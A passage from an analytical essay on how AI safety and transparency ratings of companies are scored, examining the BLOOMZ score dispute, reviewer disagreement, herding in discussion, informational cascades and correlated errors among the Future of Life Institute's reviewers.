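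To test this, the team looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something anyone can find, such as a change log or the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies with reports seem to be more open, but their lead is about 30% on this measure, compared with more than 100% on the whole index. Six easy indicators are not enough to determine how much of the remaining gap comes from the effort of reporting, but it could be a large part.

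Companies also overlook evidence in their own favour. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave a point for a document that the company did not think was good enough. Since companies began writing their own reports, the scorers have given missing answers a 0 without checking further. A busy or modest company can therefore lose points for evidence that an outside search would have found.

### BLOOMZ: 53 or 85?

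One dispute over a score became public soon after the first edition. BigScience, a year-long collaboration led by Hugging Face, had released the weights and training data of its language model BLOOMZ. Stanford CRFM used BLOOMZ to score Hugging Face and gave the company 53 out of 100, one point behind Meta in first place. EleutherAI, a research group that had taken part in BigScience, published a critique that scored BLOOMZ at 85.

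Some of the complaints are about overlooked evidence. BLOOMZ scored 0 on whether its developer disclosed who owned the computers used to train it. EleutherAI responds that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper at the start. Stanford CRFM required developers to state the information in their documentation or explicitly point to it there. If EleutherAI describes the link correctly, the 0 looks like a mistake, unless a general link to a paper does not count as explicitly pointing to a particular fact in it.

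Training data is a harder case. EleutherAI complains that BLOOMZ lost points despite extensive documentation of its data. BLOOMZ received six of the ten points in that category, missing those on the data's creators, copyright, licences and personal information. Stanford CRFM acknowledged that Hugging Face had documented much of this for BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ was built from, but found no equivalent for the data added later. EleutherAI insists that the BLOOMZ documentation links to those details too. It also thinks Stanford CRFM should have scored BLOOM instead, since BigScience built that model specifically to demonstrate transparency.

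Many of the other disputed points concern the rubric. EleutherAI counts at least seven points that BLOOMZ lost on policies about users and model behaviour, which it thinks the model's licence already covers. It also lists more than ten questions that it says make no sense for a free research model. For example, Hugging Face cannot know how many people a model affects if anyone can download it, and monitoring users would violate their trust. Releasing the weights and the training data, which EleutherAI considers the core of transparency, earns only three points out of 100.

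EleutherAI quotes the index team's reply that developers can earn points by stating that they do not store or sell user data. EleutherAI considers it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about. The team also listed six indicators on which developers score points if they release their weights. EleutherAI points out that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, scored on five of the six.

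The team evidently did not accept the new total of 85 for BLOOMZ, which would have put it far ahead. The journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), still gives 54 as the highest score. Some later changes address similar complaints, though the critique may not have prompted them. EleutherAI had objected that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they used. Since 2025, a developer in that position can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has the figure.

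The critics made mistakes too. An earlier version of *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) gave BLOOMZ a score of 87. It said the model had lost points for not disclosing the wages and locations of the people who prepared its data, but Stanford CRFM's published scores show that it received both points. The revised version drops this claim and acknowledges that the critics overlooked a point for releasing the weights. The critics also disclose that they were judging a project that they or their institutions had worked on.

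Any real errors in the 53 remained after two separate scorers, a reply from the company and a final round of verification. Hugging Face was one of the eight companies that contested scores, but the correspondence is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company raised the same points. Hugging Face may not have been the best party to ask, since by EleutherAI's count only four of the BLOOMZ paper's nineteen authors worked there.

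A recount could settle who owned the computers, but not whether a free model should lose points because nobody monitors its users. The score of 53 may therefore contain a few plain errors and still be roughly right under the index's rules. An open model could still score well under those rules. In 2024 StarCoder, another open model that Hugging Face helped build, scored 85 on the same 100 indicators, including every point for data, labour and computing. By then developers were answering each question directly and could add new information. Much of the difference between 53 and 85 may come from whether someone wrote the answers in the form the scorers needed.

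### Second looks in medicine and forensics

Researchers in other fields have measured how many errors a second person catches. In medicine, researchers doing a systematic review copy results from many published trials into one dataset, a task similar to collecting evidence from company documents. *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction in systematic reviews* (Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues, 2006) compared two ways of doing this. In one, a reviewer extracted the data and a second verified them, much as SaferAI's reviewers check finished entries. In the other, two reviewers extracted the data separately and then compared their results, as the transparency index's scorers do.

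In a small pilot study, extraction followed by verification produced about 22% more errors than double extraction, but took about 36% less time. For most outcomes, the two methods led to similar estimates of how well the treatments worked. A rating organisation might find something similar. Double scoring might correct more individual scores but often barely change a company's total, though even a small change matters when two companies are a point apart. The exact percentages may not carry over from such a small study.

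Fingerprint examiners have a harder judgment to make, because they must decide whether a smudged print from a crime scene matches a clear one. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, knowing which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of cases where the prints came from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of cases where the prints matched.

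Because several examiners had judged each pair of prints separately, the researchers could work out that a blind second examination would have caught all of the false matches but only a majority of the missed ones. False matches were rare and no second examiner repeated them, while missed matches were common because some prints were hard enough to mislead more than one person. If scoring company documents is similar, a second scorer should be better at catching a colleague's odd mistake than at finding evidence that most readers would miss. The examiners did not see one another's conclusions, however, and a reviewer who has already seen a score may go along with it.

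Unlike AI raters, the fingerprint researchers knew the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for whether a company's disclosure deserves a point, so the transparency index team can publish how often its scorers agreed, but not how often they were wrong.

### False statements and poor practices

Assessors can correctly award a point for a false statement. IBM disclosed that its eight-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build: $4 million for processing data, and $2 million each for early experiments, the final training run and later training. A scorer can check that the parts add up to the total and that the answer covers what the indicator requires. But Wan and colleagues note that outsiders would find it very difficult to estimate such costs. If IBM's figure were wrong, a second scorer would still award the point, because the answer would still pass both checks.

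A company's reply cannot independently confirm the company's own statement, and a better search does not help if it covers only what companies publish about themselves. The transparency index team leaves out news reports because they may be biased and the company may not have confirmed them. This protects companies from rumours but also excludes much of the evidence that could contradict their claims. In 2024 the team also had to trust companies to choose which model it would score, and it could not verify that they had picked their most important one.

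A company can also earn points by truthfully disclosing poor practices. In 2023, a company that said it had no way for users to give feedback would generally have earned the point on feedback, so a reader who takes that point as a sign of good practice will be misled. Similarly, a company can earn a point for disclosing its whistleblower policy even if the policy protects hardly anyone.

SaferAI's percentages leave more room to mark down a weak commitment, and a reviewer can object if a colleague has been too generous. But suppose a company promises, firmly and in detail, to test every new model for the ability to help build biological weapons, and the test it has chosen is too easy to reveal that ability. Two assessors who read only the promise would not discover that the test is inadequate, because that requires examining the test itself.

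## How discussion pulls reviewers' scores together

Unlike the fingerprint examiners, most people who check AI safety scores see a colleague's score, either before they form their own opinion or while they settle a disagreement. When people discuss a score, their opinions usually move closer together. One may have pointed out a page that the other had missed, or one may have just given in. The published score looks the same in both cases, so agreement after a discussion is hard to interpret.

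### Why a reviewer moves

Ana and Ben, the invented assessors who disagreed about a clause on outside experts, would have scored the clause 10% and 50%. Suppose Ben sees Ana's 10% first and gives it 25% instead. He could have reached that score in several ways.

He may have started from 10% and adjusted upwards until he reached a number that seemed acceptable. Psychologists call this anchoring. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which an obviously irrelevant first number still influenced people's answers.

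Ben may also have deferred to Ana because she is more senior or sounds more confident. That is reasonable if senior or confident reviewers tend to be more accurate on this kind of question, but an expert on cyberattacks may be no better than anyone else at interpreting a clause about audits.

Conformity is a third possibility. Ben may take Ana's disagreement as a sign that he has misread the clause, or he may want to avoid friction with her. The second motive can be strong. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some people publicly gave answers they knew were wrong because the rest of the group had given them. *Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, recounts that several of these people later said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results or make the others angry.

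These processes draw people towards one another, whereas group polarisation moves people who already lean the same way further in that direction. Suppose three assessors each give a framework 25%, and each has noticed a different flaw in it. When they talk, each hears two new reasons to mark the framework down and none to mark it up, so they may all finish at 10%. The new score could be right, since the flaws are real, or too low, because nobody was looking for strengths.

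### A cascade in numbers

A group can also go wrong when every member behaves sensibly. In 1992, economists described one way this happens, which they called an informational cascade. Suppose reviewers take turns announcing whether a company's disclosure earns a point, without giving reasons. Each reviewer's private reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each chooses the answer better supported by their own reading and the earlier verdicts combined. If both answers are equally supported, they follow their own reading.

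The first reviewer announces her own reading. The second also announces his own, because even if it differs from hers, the evidence is only one against one. If the first two agree and the third reviewer's reading differs, the evidence is two against one, so she joins them. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from her verdict, because he knows she would have joined them whatever her own reading was. If his reading also differs from theirs, he too faces two against one and joins them, as does every later reviewer whose reading differs.

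The first two reviewers are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the other 42% of cases they disagree, which leaves the third and fourth reviewers in the same position as the first two. Eventually a pair agrees, and the group settles on that pair's answer. The chance that this answer is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

| Reviewers | Group is wrong, speaking in turn | Majority is wrong, voting separately |
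|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
| 7 | 17% | 13% |
| 15 | 16% | 5% |

Speaking in turn doesn't make a group of three less reliable, because two matching votes are a majority anyway. The loss of reliability grows with the size of the group. Fifteen people who speak in turn are only about as reliable as five who vote separately, and adding more people hardly helps.

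A cascade also makes a group's verdict look far more reliable than it is. In 9% of cases, all fifteen reviewers give the same wrong answer. When all fifteen agree, an outsider who assumed they had judged independently would put the odds that they are right at more than 300,000 to 1. The true odds are 49 to 9, or about 5 to 1.

The example depends on reviewers hearing verdicts without reasons. If the third reviewer learned that the first two had relied on an outdated policy, she could discount their verdicts. The example also assumes that people give a colleague's reading as much weight as their own. Stubborn reviewers make cascades less likely, because a verdict from someone who ignores the others still adds new information.

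### Four panels, the same applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of panels of scientists, who score applications alone and then meet. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, reproduced this procedure to see how the meeting affects the scores. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and gave them 25 real applications for cancer research, most of which went to more than one panel.

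In each panel, three reviewers separately scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel set aside the worst-scoring half of its applications and spent about 15 minutes on each of the others. For each one, the three reviewers announced their scores and summarised their opinions, the whole panel discussed the application, and the reviewers then announced their final scores.

Discussion brought the three reviewers' scores closer together in every panel. In the first panel, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. Agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from an average of 0.09 to 0.55, but agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to 0.10.

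All four panels discussed one application, which Pier and colleagues call "Henry". Each figure here is the average of a panel's three assigned reviewers.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| After discussion | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The first two panels began with the same average and finished two points apart. An applicant's result therefore depended heavily on which panel discussed the application.

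The drop from 0.23 to 0.10 is weak evidence that discussion drove the panels apart, because the first figure covers all 25 applications and the second covers only those that panels discussed. In a note, Pier and colleagues give the earlier figure for the discussed applications alone, which is −0.01. On those applications, the panels hardly agreed with one another either before or after discussion.

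Pier and colleagues also found that the gap between the panels' average scores widened from 0.71 points to 1.31. Part of this may be because panels discussed only applications with good first scores, which were bound to be close together, so the later scores had more room to spread. Still, the experiment shows that discussion made reviewers within each panel agree much more with one another without bringing the panels closer together.

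The researchers filmed the meetings, so they could watch some of the scores change. In the first panel, three reviewers each announced a final score of 4 for an application called "Molloy". The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was "a very high score", meaning a very good one. One reviewer changed her score to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. A second panel started from the same average, 3.0, and also finished there.

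Across the four meetings, panels whose members challenged one another's scores more often also changed their scores more. Score changes showed no such correlation with how often reviewers explained their own scores. With only four panels, these correlations are weak evidence.

Other studies support the main result. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and gave both the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar study of doctors who worked in pairs to judge the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within a pair but not between doctors from different pairs.

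Discussion changes scores less when reviewers already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European Union research grants, reports that experts' separate scores were close to one another and to the score they reached after meeting. Even where reviewers disagree more, discussion leaves most funding decisions unchanged. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites some studies estimating that discussion moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the line between funding and rejection.

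### Scores from invented colleagues

In a real meeting, the influence of a colleague's score is hard to separate from the influence of their arguments. Teplitskiy and colleagues separated the two in an online experiment, for which they recruited 277 medical-school faculty members to review 47 short research proposals. After a reviewer gave a proposal an overall score from 1 to 8, the screen displayed a made-up range of scores, such as 2 to 5, that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers set this range entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score.

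Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these cases. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. In a control group of 30 reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again and had the same chance to revise it, nobody changed their score.

The experiment shows that experts will revise a score without hearing any arguments. The scores they were shown were invented and contained no information about the proposals, so the reviewers can't have changed their own scores because they learned something true. Simple social pressure doesn't explain the changes either, because the reviewers were anonymous to one another. But a reviewer who believes that several other experts all scored a proposal lower has a good reason to reconsider, and Teplitskiy and colleagues' model implies that most reviewers should have changed their scores more often than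 they did.

The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than the rest, and women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men, after adjustment for rank, stated confidence and other factors. When a group revises its scores, the opinions of those who change theirs least count for more. This can happen even if nobody knows who is senior, so hiding names does not remove the effect.

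Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, added a second experiment with larger grants, in which 92 evaluators assessed 50 proposals. In both experiments, evaluators who saw scores lower than their own adjusted their scores by more points than those who saw higher ones. In the second, the researchers also asked for written explanations. Evaluators who had seen lower scores tended to look for further weaknesses, while those who had seen similar or higher scores wrote more about their confidence in their original judgment.

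### Whether the first speaker wins

In the cascade example, the first speakers have great influence. Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers submit written reviews and scores before they discuss a paper. The researchers chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers picked at random, and the least favourable reviewer to open it for the other 789. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that the same kinds of reviewers would take part in both groups.

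Reviewers did not always comply, but the intervention worked well enough for a fair test. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. If the first speaker had undue influence, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers from the first group. It accepted a smaller share, 21% compared with 25% in the second group, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

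Scores still converged, with the standard deviation of a paper's scores falling from about 1.1 points on a six-point scale by 0.23 in one group and 0.21 in the other. Reviewers who opened a discussion moved towards the average of the initial scores, and the others moved towards them. The average changed by only 0.01, so scores did not become harsher or kinder overall, though the average would not show polarisation that raised scores on some papers and lowered them on others.

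Some earlier laboratory studies had found that the first proposal in a discussion carries extra weight. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that in two of these studies people chose when to speak, so the first speakers may have been unusually forceful. Another difference that seems at least as important is that the conference reviewers had all written down a score and their reasons before anyone spoke, and could read one another's reviews. Those reviews revealed the private judgments that must stay hidden for a cascade to occur.

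Reviewers' scores also moved closer together in later data from another conference. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores before and after authors replied to their reviewers, using more than 70,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. At least three-quarters of scores did not change, but the average disagreement between reviewers of the same paper fell by 9% to 10%. Many of the changes came within an hour of the reviews' release, which suggests that some reviewers were reacting to one another's scores rather than to the authors.

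Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they cannot tell how much other reviewers influenced the scores and how much the authors' replies did. They also report that disagreement fell by over 40% for papers that the conference chose for talks. I would not read much into that figure, because a paper needed high final scores from nearly every reviewer to be chosen.

*Paper Copilot* (2025), another analysis of the 2025 conference, reports that consensus dropped sharply when discussion opened and that reviewers of the strongest papers converged only later.

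Writing down a score first could make reviewers cling to it. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial of this with 108 researchers and found no significant sign that reviewers were anchored to their own first scores. They did not test whether reviewers anchor to someone else's score, which is the greater worry when a reviewer checks a colleague's work.

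### Learning something or giving way

Discussion can correct mistakes. If one assessor has missed a document, another can point it out, whereas averaging their two scores without discussion would leave half of the error in the result. A reviewer who moves from 0 to 1 because a colleague has found the page where a company names its computing provider is making the kind of correction a second look is meant to produce. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that it is generally good to take other opinions into account, especially those of serious experts.

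Asking questions with known answers is one way to tell whether people are learning from each other or just conforming. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six such questions, including how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006 (198). The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times, and earned money for accurate estimates. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates for some questions, and no information about the others' estimates for the rest.

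Seeing other people's estimates made the students' estimates much more alike but hardly changed the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also tended to fall nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so someone who consulted the group afterwards would have been more likely to overlook it. The students still became more confident than those who hadn't seen anyone else's estimates.

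A piece of arithmetic explains how people can converge and improve individually while the group gets no better. For any set of estimates,

error of the average = average individual error − diversity,

where errors are squared distances from the truth and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the right answer is 50 and three people say 20, 30 and 70. Their average is 40, so its squared error is 100. Their individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 567, and their diversity is 467. If they talk and all settle on 40, the average individual error falls from 567 to 100. The error of the group's average is still 100, and now all three people agree on the wrong number.

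*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports one of the more favourable experiments. People in groups of six guessed proportions, and the median individual error fell from 11.9 to 9.8 on a 100-point scale after they had seen one another's guesses. Individual guesses did improve, but people could have achieved this merely by moving towards the middle. An organisation that averaged the first guesses might have done just as well.

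Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helped or harmed a group depended on the spread of its members' first estimates together with how far influence was concentrated in a few people. For example, following an influential member helps if that member is right and most of the group is slightly wrong, but does harm if the influential member is wrong.

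Most judgments about a company's safety policy can't be checked against a correct answer, but comparing separate groups can help show whether discussion mainly passes on facts. If it does, two groups that discuss the same documents separately should move closer to each other, because the facts are the same for both. Pier and colleagues' panels did not move closer together. Even if they had, that would not prove that discussion had mainly passed on facts, since two groups with the same blind spot would also agree.

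Reviewers' written reasons can also suggest why their scores changed. A reviewer who has learned that an experiment is badly designed should lower the score for method as well as the overall score. In the NIH data that *NIH peer review* analyses, only 43% of assigned reviewers who changed an overall score after discussion also changed any score for a specific criterion. Some of the rest may have given way to the panel, while others may have weighed the same strengths and weaknesses differently or not bothered to update the form.

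### Reconciliation and review in AI safety ratings

The transparency index's double scoring protects against a cascade because both scorers commit to a score and an argument before they talk. In the discussion that follows, one scorer may learn of a document they overlooked, but the two can settle a dispute over wording only if one of them gives way.

A persuasive scorer probably changes the totals only modestly. Suppose half of the 138 disputes in 2025 were about wording, one scorer was the more lenient in all 69 of them, and that scorer won 70% of the arguments instead of 50%. The thirteen companies would gain about 14 points in total, or roughly one each, which would hardly change the ranking unless different pairs scored different companies.

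SaferAI's reviewers saw a colleague's score and reasons before they formed an opinion, which makes their position more like that of the medical reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study. SaferAI's reviewers had the advantage that they could check the reasons against the quoted text, but the medical reviewers had scored the proposals themselves before they saw anyone else's score. Without such a first score, nobody can tell whether the colleague's score influenced a SaferAI reviewer.

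A cascade is less of a concern at SaferAI because only three people looked at any one score, and in the worked example a group of three loses no accuracy by speaking in turn. But anchoring and deference can affect even two people. SaferAI's rule of revising scores until disagreements were minimal may add to the pressure to agree, because people can satisfy the rule by giving way as well as by finding the right score.

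If Lane and colleagues' result carries over, critical reviewers will sway generous ones more than the reverse, and ratings that rely on discussion will be somewhat too harsh. The transparency index's scorers had habits that raised scores, such as rounding up in the first two editions. They also rejected most of the companies' objections in 2023, though refusing a company may be easier than refusing a colleague.

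None of the three organisations appears to have tested how discussion affects its own scores. The transparency index's dispute counts show how often its scorers disagreed before they talked, but not whether a second pair, working separately, would have settled the same disputes the same way. That comparison would matter most for disputes about wording, which no document can settle.

The Future of Life Institute describes no discussion among its reviewers, so they have less opportunity to sway one another. But most of its July 2026 panel had served before, and the previous edition's grades are public. Reviewers who remember that a company got a D last time may all start from that grade. Liu and colleagues' trial gives some reason to think that a reviewer's own earlier grade has little influence on their next one, but a published average of everyone's grades is closer to what Lorenz and colleagues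 showed their students.

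## When reviewers share sources, training and outlook

Because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade separately, one reviewer's mistake can partly cancel out another's, but only if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the institute's staff overlook a company's whistleblowing policy when they prepare the evidence, so all five reviewers grade the company's governance half a point too low. The average is then also half a point too low, even if the reviewers have never spoken to one another. If only one of the five had missed the policy, the average would have been 0.1 points too low.

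Statisticians use the term "correlated errors" for mistakes that tend to occur together. The common cause can be a shared source, similar training or a similar view of what matters.

### What correlated errors do to an average

Suppose each of k reviewers makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one reviewer's error is no guide to another's. If ρ is 1, they all make the same error. The variance of the sum of the errors is k variances of σ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², because each pair of reviewers counts twice. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

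variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

For seven reviewers with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is σ²(0.5 + 0.5/7), or about 0.57σ². Independent reviewers would have a variance of σ²/k, so the seven are equivalent to only 1.75 independent ones (1/0.57). Adding reviewers shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation. A thousand such reviewers would be equivalent to just under two independent ones.

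| Correlation between errors | Independent reviewers that a panel of seven is worth | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | none |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If single grades have an error of 0.7 grade points (one standard deviation), the average of seven independent grades has an error of 0.26. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average has an error of 0.53. The same calculation applies to a panel of language models, whose errors can also be correlated.

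If all the reviewers are too harsh on every company by the same amount, the grades are wrong but the ranking stays the same. However, an error in their shared evidence about one company can change the ranking.

### Why agreement statistics miss them

Agreement statistics compare reviewers with one another, so an error that all of them make doesn't lower the measured agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) even counts such an error as a real difference between companies.

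Suppose the grades that companies deserve have a variance of 0.5, and each reviewer's error has a variance of 0.4. If the errors are unrelated, a single reviewer's ICC is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, and the average of seven reviewers has a reliability of 0.90. Now suppose that half of the error variance is shared, so that ρ is 0.5. The shared 0.2 looks like variation between companies, so the ICC rises to 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average a reliability of 0.96. But only 69% of the variance in the averages comes from what the companies deserve, down from 90% when the errors were unrelated.

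Double scoring has the same weakness. The estimate of six or seven shared errors per 1,000 scores in the 2023 transparency index assumed that the two scorers' mistakes were unrelated. If each scorer is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The observed disagreement rate was 14.8%, so the estimate of shared errors depends on the value assumed for ρ.

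| Correlation between the two scorers' errors | How often each scorer is wrong | Scores that both get wrong, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 6 or 7 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 107 |

All three rows produce exactly the same agreement rate, so nobody can use that rate to tell which row is closest to the truth.

### One set of evidence for seven reviewers

The institute's staff prepared the grading sheets, and every member of its panel received the same ones. Sharing evidence this way means that a company's grade doesn't depend on which reviewer searched harder, but any gap in the evidence affects every grade.

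The sheets also contain interpretation. On Anthropic, for example, the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote that "leadership conviction and corporate commitment have begun to move in opposite directions", because the company's public warnings had sharpened while its safety commitments had weakened. The most consistent theme in the reviewers' comments on that domain was a gap between what leaders say and what companies do, which they saw most clearly at Google DeepMind and xAI. The reviewers may well have noticed this gap themselves, since several follow these companies closely, but the sheets may also have prompted them to look for it.

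Another shared source is a guide to Chinese regulation, which the institute includes so that reviewers won't judge Chinese companies by Western assumptions. The staff explain that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary safety promises partly because the government sets expectations through laws, standards and drafts. They let reviewers decide how much a draft law should count compared with a company's own promise. Without the guide, the reviewers might all have been too harsh on Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, but if it overstates how strongly Chinese rules bind companies, several reviewers could be too generous to all three at once.

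### Evidence that passes between ratings

The raters also use one another's work. The institute draws on SaferAI for safety frameworks and on AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research for existential safety. It adds papers published since the last update and papers from companies the list doesn't cover, so an older paper that AI Lab Watch overlooked at a company it does cover could be missing.

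Two of the institute's indicators of current harms are safety benchmarks from Stanford CRFM, which also produces the transparency index. Percy Liang and Kevin Klyman worked on both the index and one of these benchmarks, AIR-Bench. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded cyberattack capability thresholds that xAI had set in its draft framework and then removed.

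Agreement between these ratings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. SaferAI and the institute ranked nine of ten pairs of companies in the same order, but if SaferAI's staff had overlooked a commitment in Meta's framework, Meta's score might have been too low in both ratings. By the formula above, two ratings whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.33 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, and probably lower for overall scores than for framework scores, because the institute also grades five other domains.

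### Reviewers who share a standard

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and others published in 2025. Campos also wrote the ratings with five co-authors, and the six reviewed the scores among themselves. People who know the framework well are good at spotting a misapplied criterion but less likely to ask whether the criterion should be included.

For example, the framework borrows the idea of a stated risk tolerance from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Someone who thinks that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe would object to the criterion itself, and checking scores against it would not reveal this objection. The criteria do have some outside support. Stelling and colleagues note that many include practices that a broad group of experts endorsed in 2023, and that some resemble provisions in the EU's code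 of practice for AI developers.

SaferAI's rating of the Canadian company Cohere shows how a difference in outlook can affect a score. Cohere's framework excludes the risk that AI systems will act autonomously or copy themselves because, it says, studies of these dangers lack mature methods and often have no clear account of how the harm would happen. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company justifies leaving out risks, and Cohere got no more than 10% on it. The assessors may have wanted more detail than Cohere gave, but a reviewer who shared its doubts might have given more credit for the argument. Cohere also came last overall, though it scored poorly on many criteria unrelated to this dispute.

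Wan and colleagues had the transparency index's criteria checked more widely, asking an advisory board and outside AI researchers to review the 2025 indicators. That review could expose a poor indicator before scoring began, but it did not cover the scores.

### Who sits on the panel

The Future of Life Institute names its seven reviewers. Stuart Russell, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are university researchers in machine learning or related fields. Robert Trager studies international governance at Oxford, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They work in at least four countries, though Krueger and Maharaj both belong to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

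At least four of the seven have publicly endorsed the view that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that makes reducing this risk a priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Zeng signed it, and a longer list from the center also includes Li and Krueger. Krueger initiated the statement.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed, so the signature doesn't distinguish the panel from the companies it grades. Their companies are the three ranked highest. This may be because leaders who take extreme risks seriously do more of what the index rewards, or because the reviewers more readily trust leaders who share their concerns. Either or both could be true, and the grades alone can't show which.

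Some reviewers also have ties to the institute's own campaigns. Zeng signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argued that it is better to slow down and lay a foundation for safety. Encode, then called Encode Justice, wrote an open letter with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023.

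### An indicator from the institute's own campaign

One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support.

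Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the institute organised the statement. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Russell among the signatories and quotes him as saying that the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

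The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition and explains why endorsing it matters, but leaves out that the institute organised it. The reviewers probably knew, since one of them had signed it. Other readers may not realise that the institute is measuring support for its own campaign.

Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. This is defensible, because answering is a form of openness and the answers become evidence. But a company also loses credit if it declines because it considers the survey unhelpful or disagrees with the institute's aims.

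These two indicators could have affected at least one ranking. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement. Alibaba Cloud did not answer, and the sheet lists no signatures from its staff. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If the reviewers had weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, one extra letter grade on each of these two would have raised Z.ai's overall score by 0.03, three times its lead. But reviewers choose their own weights and may have given these two indicators none.

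A third indicator covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders talk about catastrophic outcomes from AI. The institute includes it because it believes these leaders know more than anyone about what their systems can do, so the public needs to hear their warnings. But a leader who sincerely finds such outcomes far-fetched will score badly for saying so. Reviewers described Mistral as the most dismissive of these risks, and it received a D− for information sharing, its best grade in any domain.

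### How far the outlook moves the grades

Existential safety is the domain that most clearly reflects the institute's concerns. Readers who think humans are unlikely to lose control of AI can estimate the index without this domain. Multiplying a company's overall score by six and subtracting its existential safety grade gives the total for the other five domains. The result is a range because the institute publishes the domain grade only as a letter.

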